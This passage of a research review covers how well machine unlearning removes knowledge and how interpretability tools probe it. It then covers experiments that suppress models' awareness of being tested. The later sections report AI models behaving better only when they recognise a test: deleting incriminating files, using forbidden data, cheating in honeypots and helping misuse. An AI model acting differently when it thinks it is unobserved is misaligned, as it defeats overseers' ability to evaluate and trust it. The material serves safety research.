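|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The overall score was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still usable. The logit lens, which uses a fixed readout to convert intermediate activations directly into token scores, gave 0.801 for the same example. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the logit lens did not detect it, but the model's later layers could still use it.

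The full model keeps its own activations at earlier words, so later layers might recover the answer from them. Comparing with the retain model helps control for this, because later layers could do the same when the retain model's activations are used.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models whose training history they knew. Models trained without half of the facts scored between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on their size. They also compared 30 models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them. In pairs of one model from each group, the score ranked the model trained without the facts as more thoroughly erased 97.1% of the time. The best of the 19 other measures did so 94.7% of the time. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

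Only two of the eight unlearning methods compared had depth scores above 0.77 at the settings with the best overall results. One of them, UNDIAL, did very badly on tests that use a model's outputs to infer whether a text was in its training data, so a high depth score doesn't show by itself that the knowledge is gone. Scores can also vary by question type within one model. In a model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while every other type averaged below 0.05.

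The score can't distinguish erasure from damage, since scrambled activations would also ruin the full model's answer. The facts all came from TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on information about invented authors. Knowledge that a model picked up from many documents during pretraining may be harder to remove or measure.

### Restoring what unlearning changed

Jang and colleagues intervened on the unlearned model itself. They fine-tuned an image classifier on ten classes, applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to that class. Deleting these features from the original classifier lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and barely affected the others. They then edited the same features in the unlearned models:

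new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The table shows accuracy on pictures of gas pumps, the class the models had supposedly forgotten. "Retrain" starts again from the pretrained network and fine-tunes it without any gas pump pictures.

| Method | Before the edit | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 9 | Edit at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 4.3% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
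| SalUn | 0% | 33.2% | 97.1% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 84.7% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 13.6% | 21.6% | 38.6% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrain | 0% | 43.4% | 84.8% | 99.0% |

On another dataset, where the forgotten class was birds, the accuracy of the model trained on random labels rose from 0% to 100% at all three layers. A model can therefore score 0% on a forgotten class and still have its accuracy almost fully restored.

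But the edit can also add features that the unlearned model no longer represents, because the restored values come from the original model. The factor of 10 takes these values far past their original level. If a feature was 3 originally and 1 after unlearning, the edit sets it to 21. Success shows that the later layers still respond to the class's features, but the earlier layers may no longer produce them. EU-K resets layers, and if these come after the edit, its 0% could mean that the reset layers can no longer use features that earlier layers still contain.

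An edit could also make a model answer "gas pump" to everything. Jang and colleagues report restored accuracy only for the forgotten class, so they can't rule this out.

### A small model where every part is known

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show why such controls matter in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. They built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features. Two features, A and B, point in opposite directions, so deleting B's direction also deletes A. They trained each network to stop outputting B without changing the compression step.

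The output for B is ReLU(score + bias), and the bias can hide a score that distinguishes B from A. Suppose the score is 0.5 when only B is present and −0.5 when only A is. With a bias of −0.8, the sums are −0.3 and −1.3, so the output is 0 in both cases. Restoring an earlier bias of −0.1 gives 0.4 for B and still 0 for A. Taking the absolute values of −0.3 and −1.3 instead gives 0.3 for B and 1.3 for A, so the output returns but is higher when B is absent.

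The real networks behaved the same way. Samanta and colleagues measured how often the output was higher on an input with B than on one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Across 100 networks, suppression left an average of 0.505, and restoring the single bias raised it to 0.815. Taking the absolute value lowered it to 0.159. Recovery was partial even with the right bias. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

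The result changed when the compression step could also learn. Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output, and the length of B's contribution to the compressed numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was unrelated to the other features, so it added noise to the reconstructions of those features, and training reduced that noise. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink.

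Linear probes for B then fell almost to chance, but decision trees still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. The information was still there, but so faint that adding a little noise to the compressed numbers reduced the trees' score to 0.506. How much an unlearning method leaves behind may therefore depend on which weights it can change, though a network this small is a poor guide to how much remains in a language model.

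### Further training

Another test is to train the unlearned model a little more and see whether the lost ability returns. The new training data mustn't contain the tested answers, or the model could learn them again. A model that never had the knowledge can also acquire it, so the best evidence of leftover knowledge is that the unlearned model recovers it faster than a model that was never trained on the unlearned data.

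*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) measured how much knowledge could be recovered after unlearning with gradient ascent, RMU and training on false facts. For knowledge from pretraining, at least 88% of the original accuracy returned in every case where unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities. Later work hasn't overturned this. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and concluded that they tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly.

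Researchers would like to predict how much knowledge a model can recover after unlearning without having to run recovery tests. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, found that the arrangement of a model's hidden states correlates with how much knowledge different recovery tests bring back. But the direction of the correlation depends on the test, so no single arrangement indicates that the knowledge is safely forgotten.

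### The model that never saw the data

Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean matching a model retrained without the unwanted data. If D is the training set and F is the part to forget, the reference is a model trained on everything in D except F. Training involves randomness, so the definition compares distributions of models. One version requires that, for every set of possible models S,

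Pr(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that it is hard to tell the two kinds of model apart.

Under this definition, a model can unlearn F and still know facts that F contains. If F is one article about the Eiffel Tower, the retrained model will still know where the tower is from other articles, and a correctly unlearned model should know it too. To stop a model helping with a weapon, however, a developer needs the knowledge to be absent or inaccessible wherever it came from. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of whether an ability has been suppressed, partly because it specifies no set of documents to remove.

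The "Retrain" row in the table above shows how much the two standards can differ. That classifier had never seen a gas pump during fine-tuning, so it meets the data-removal standard by construction, yet restoration raised its accuracy to 99%. On the bird dataset, restoration raised accuracy to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection, which had already given the network general visual features. They conclude that even retraining only suppressed the class.

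High recovery is therefore evidence that the fine-tuning pictures still influence the model only if it exceeds the recovery after retraining. At layer 10, recovery is practically the same with random labels (99.8%) as with retraining (99.0%), so there is no evidence that the forgotten pictures left a trace. At layer 8, L1-Sparse recovers 84.7% against 43.4% for retraining, which is more suspicious. SSD recovers less than retraining at every layer, which is good if the aim is to remove all representation of gas pumps but goes too far if the aim is to match retraining.

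Pretraining may be only part of the explanation. It can explain why later layers respond to gas pumps, but the classifier was retrained without examples linking gas pumps to their label. The amplified edit might instead make the other nine labels unlikely, leaving "gas pump" as the default.

Retraining a large language model without the data, to produce a "retain model" for comparison, is usually too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model saw the data. Without a retain model, Lee and colleagues' patching test can still rank unlearned models in almost the same order as it does with one (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it can't measure how close any of them is to a model that never learned the data.

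### Would a model trained without it do worse?

Retraining can test whether useful information remains after an ablation, which the ablation alone doesn't show. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value. An image classifier's score fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on pictures altered in the same way scored 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore didn't come from a lack of useful information in the remaining pixels.

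Hooker and colleagues' method, remove and retrain (ROAR), ranks pixels by their supposed importance, removes the top-ranked ones from both the training and test pictures, and trains a new model from scratch. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But as they acknowledge, the retrained model isn't the one they set out to explain, and it can learn to use redundant information that the original ignored.

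A model can depend on an input even when a model trained without that input would do just as well. Suppose a model must recover a signal s from three inputs, s + n, s − n and n, where n is noise. One model subtracts the third input from the first and gets exactly s. With s = 1 and n = 5, the inputs are 6, −4 and 5, and the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Setting the third input to zero changes the output to 6, so this model depends on it. A new model trained without the third input can average the other two and also get (6 − 4)/2 = 1.

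A model can still benefit from training data that it can no longer reproduce. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to maths problems. The model may no longer be able to reproduce any of the solutions, and its answers may not depend on recalling them. But a model trained without the solutions could still be worse at maths, because they helped to build a general skill. Asking the unlearned model to repeat the solutions wouldn't detect that influence.

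### Unlearning by suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more precise way to unlearn, by switching off the features for an unwanted topic. Farrell and colleagues made an early attempt at this on two small Gemma models, using only WMDP biology questions that the models answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. In their first example, setting a relevant feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99%. The answer changed only when they forced the feature to about −18, although these features are never negative in normal use.

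This is steering more than ablation, and it doesn't show that the intact model needed the feature. To check whether any large disturbance would work, Farrell and colleagues kept the same trigger but inserted the directions of random features. In one model, this caused much less unlearning and more general damage. In the other, the random features worked just as well, so the content of the chosen features may not have mattered there.

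Suppressing several features at once could make the model fail many questions, but it harmed unrelated multiple-choice answers more than RMU did. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the side effects to suppressing a feature wherever it is active, regardless of context, and makes the intervention depend on the input instead. These feature interventions happen at run time, so the original knowledge remains in the weights.

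Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use the features to guide a change in the weights. They fine-tune the model to reduce the activity of selected features on hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the originals. These are their results for biology in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Hazardous questions | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
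| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the target behaviour than RMU with fewer side effects, though fluency on biological topics still fell by more than a third. CRISP's training objective rewards inactive features, and a model could meet it by moving information into directions the autoencoder doesn't read. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain in the model and leave resistance to recovery for future work.

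A stricter comparison gives less reason for optimism. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They trained its weights to shrink activations along 64 directions in each of three layers. The directions came from features associated with hazardous cybersecurity text, from randomly chosen features, or from random numbers. At a strong setting, the results were:

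| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random numbers | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

The selected features had the largest effect on the target and the largest side effects. At a weaker setting, the average cybersecurity score over three training runs fell to 41.2% with selected features and 41.1% with random numbers.

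When Seo and Kim let the model write its own answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, 91 replies were empty, and 90 were empty when they used randomly generated directions instead. The score of 26.8% may therefore not show that the knowledge is gone, even though it looks like nearly complete forgetting.

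## Does a model's good behaviour depend on recognising a test?

AI companies test new models partly by putting them in invented situations where they could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of their own misconduct. Recent models often recognise these situations as tests and sometimes say so in their answers. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. To check for this, researchers have suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and rerun the test. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppression caused misbehaviour in some tests but not others. Even with suppression, the final version of the model never misbehaved more than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without it.

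### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 safety report on the model, describes the experiment. To locate the representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They looked for features that had become more active on safety tests by the end of training. Four seemed relevant, including one for "fake or suspicious content" and one for fictional content. The researchers added six features found in other ways, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. They also made four vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

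They suppressed these 14 vectors one at a time, at every token, and reran the tests. The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

| Test | Intact model mentions the test | Intact model misbehaves | Model misbehaves after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | At most a few of 50 prompts |
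| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention the test less often. For most vectors, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features, using vectors as long as those for the chosen features. The model mentioned the test less often than usual, though the drop was smaller than with the chosen features. It never misbehaved in up to 1,000 control runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 8%, even though this was the highest of 14 results. A single case in 100 is much weaker evidence. The control also doesn't cover the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those to the same length.

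The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier version of the model. Suppression raised misbehaviour much more than in the final model, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. They concluded that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. But suppression also eliminated almost all mentions of tests in the earlier version, and it seems to have been less thorough in the final model. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from weaker suppression.

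### Suppression can go past zero

In this experiment, the researchers subtracted the same vector everywhere. A strict ablation would instead project out however much of the direction each activation contained. For example, if one token's activation contains 2 units of a "this is a test" direction and another's contains none, projection leaves both at 0, while subtracting 5 units leaves them at −3 and −5.

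Subtracting a vector made from a pair of prompts pushes the model towards the opposite prompt, such as "this is real". The experiment therefore tests whether the model behaves worse when pushed towards treating the scenario as real. That is close to what a safety tester wants to know, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had no view either way. The researchers also chose the strength case by case to get the largest visible effects without making the output incoherent. The 8–9% therefore reflects one strong push, and a projection might have had a smaller effect.

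### What a rise in misbehaviour could mean

Safety researchers worry that the intact model behaved well because it recognised the test. This needn't involve deliberate deception. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In a smaller experiment with 50 longer, automated conversations, most of the additional misbehaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, and the model didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

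The vectors may also have represented something besides test awareness. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent ethics. But the "fake or suspicious content" feature is a doubtful case, because it also makes the model more likely to write words like "fraud". A model that is less likely to recognise fraud might help with it whether or not it recognises a test. This feature's vector was one of two that increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the longer conversations.

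The random control doesn't fully rule out general damage. In one honeypot, the intact model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention being tested. After the researchers suppressed a vector that separates "testing" from "conversation", the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The researchers take this as a hint that unspoken awareness of the test had affected the original answer, but they also say that suppression may have weakened the model's reasoning. General damage explains a second example less well. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy, so it had at least understood the rule.

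Runs without suppression can help decide between these explanations. The researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the four features that had grown during training were slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would misbehave. They may therefore contribute to good behaviour in ordinary runs, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

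### What an unchanged result could mean

In the financial crimes scenarios, the model never misbehaved with or without suppression, but the intact model mentioned a test in only 10% of cases. If it seldom recognised the scenarios as tests, there was little awareness to suppress, and the result is weak evidence about tests that it does recognise. The research sabotage result is more informative because the model mentioned the test every time, yet suppression caused at most a few cases of misbehaviour.

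Even there, the suppression may have been incomplete. The model can recognise a test from many clues, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient chance to escape detection, and it may represent this recognition along several directions. Suppressing one could leave the others intact, and later layers could rebuild the suppressed representation from the same clues, much as they compensate for other deletions.

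It is difficult to check whether a model still recognises a test after suppression, because counting how often it mentions a test misses recognition that it doesn't state. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words, and estimated that 7.6% of the model's turns in automated safety conversations showed awareness of a test, usually without the model mentioning it. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with this tool, so a low score on either one wouldn't prove that suppression had worked.

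One way to validate the method is to try it on a model known to behave differently in tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training such models.

### Later system cards

Anthropic used the same general method on Claude Opus 4.6 and then on an early version of Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the researchers averaged over many matched prompts to make three vectors, one each for the concepts of being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when observed. They suppressed each vector across all layers, which should make it harder for later layers to rebuild the concept. They set the suppression strength to about the highest level at which strange outputs remained negligible.

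The random vectors were also better matched to the real ones than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because they too came from pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". However, the vector for acting differently when observed isolates awareness less well than the Sonnet 4.5 vectors, because its prompts also describe the agent's conduct.

Suppressing each of the three vectors made Mythos Preview mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. As with Sonnet 4.5, recognising tests seems to account for part of the model's good behaviour, most clearly its refusal of harmful requests.

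Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes another suppression experiment and also applies the method to a related concept, awareness of being graded. It reports that steering against this awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can also change what the model reads instead of the model itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to the start of a honeypot: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

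This is direct evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on what it reads about being tested. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose the change that seemed most revealing and a scenario where the model was known to cheat, so the size of the drop may differ in other scenarios.

The line also both announces a test and gives a clue about what the test measures. An experiment at OpenAI suggests that the clue matters more. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how models respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling the models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed their success rate substantially, and a correct description moved it in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. An experimenter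 could find out which part of peralice's line had the effect by mentioning the benchmark without saying what it measures.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six of their models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a model may comply with a harmful request more readily if it thinks there are no real consequences. Its researchers steered several open-weight models towards and away from test awareness. The abstract under the study's other title, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that this steering significantly affected safety and that the effect differed between models.

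Fable 5.2's response to a single line may be unusual. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports about 32,000 runs with six models. Whether a prompt looked like an evaluation or real use predicted changes in how often the models refused, but no single added clause had a reliable effect after correction for multiple tests.

Changing the prompt keeps the model in states that real text can produce, and anyone with access to the model can do it. But adding a clue is much easier than removing every clue a model might notice. Adding a clue also can't reveal much about a model that already behaves perfectly in a test, because its misbehaviour can't fall below zero. Experimenters can test such a model by suppressing its concept of a test, without knowing which clues revealed the test.

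Testers can remove some clues by basing scenarios on real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that probes for test awareness couldn't distinguish scenarios based on real coding sessions from the sessions themselves. But when the researchers asked the model afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test, its ratings distinguished them to some extent. Testers also have no real sessions to copy for some dangerous situations.

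The two methods would be more informative together. If peralice's line works by activating a representation of being tested, suppressing that representation while keeping the line should raise Fable 5.2's cheating from 7% back towards 34%. If cheating stayed near 7%, either the line works in some other way or the suppression failed.

### How common is it, and how much does it matter?

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) criticises Claude Mythos 5.2's system card for not making clear how common test awareness is, and for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards.

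The main disputed figure is the 43% of automated safety conversations that scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. By the definition that cheema quotes, an investigating model examines the internal activations, and a conversation scores 6 only if a judge then finds that they connect awareness of the test to a specific choice.

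The score therefore partly reflects behaviour, but it can't replace an intervention. A judge who links awareness to a choice hasn't observed what the model would have chosen without that awareness. The model might have made the same choice anyway, or behaved better or worse. So the 43% doesn't mean Mythos 5.2 would misbehave in 43% of these conversations if it thought they were real. If cheema's account of the card is right, the obvious way to estimate the effect of awareness would be a suppression experiment like the one Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 five months earlier.
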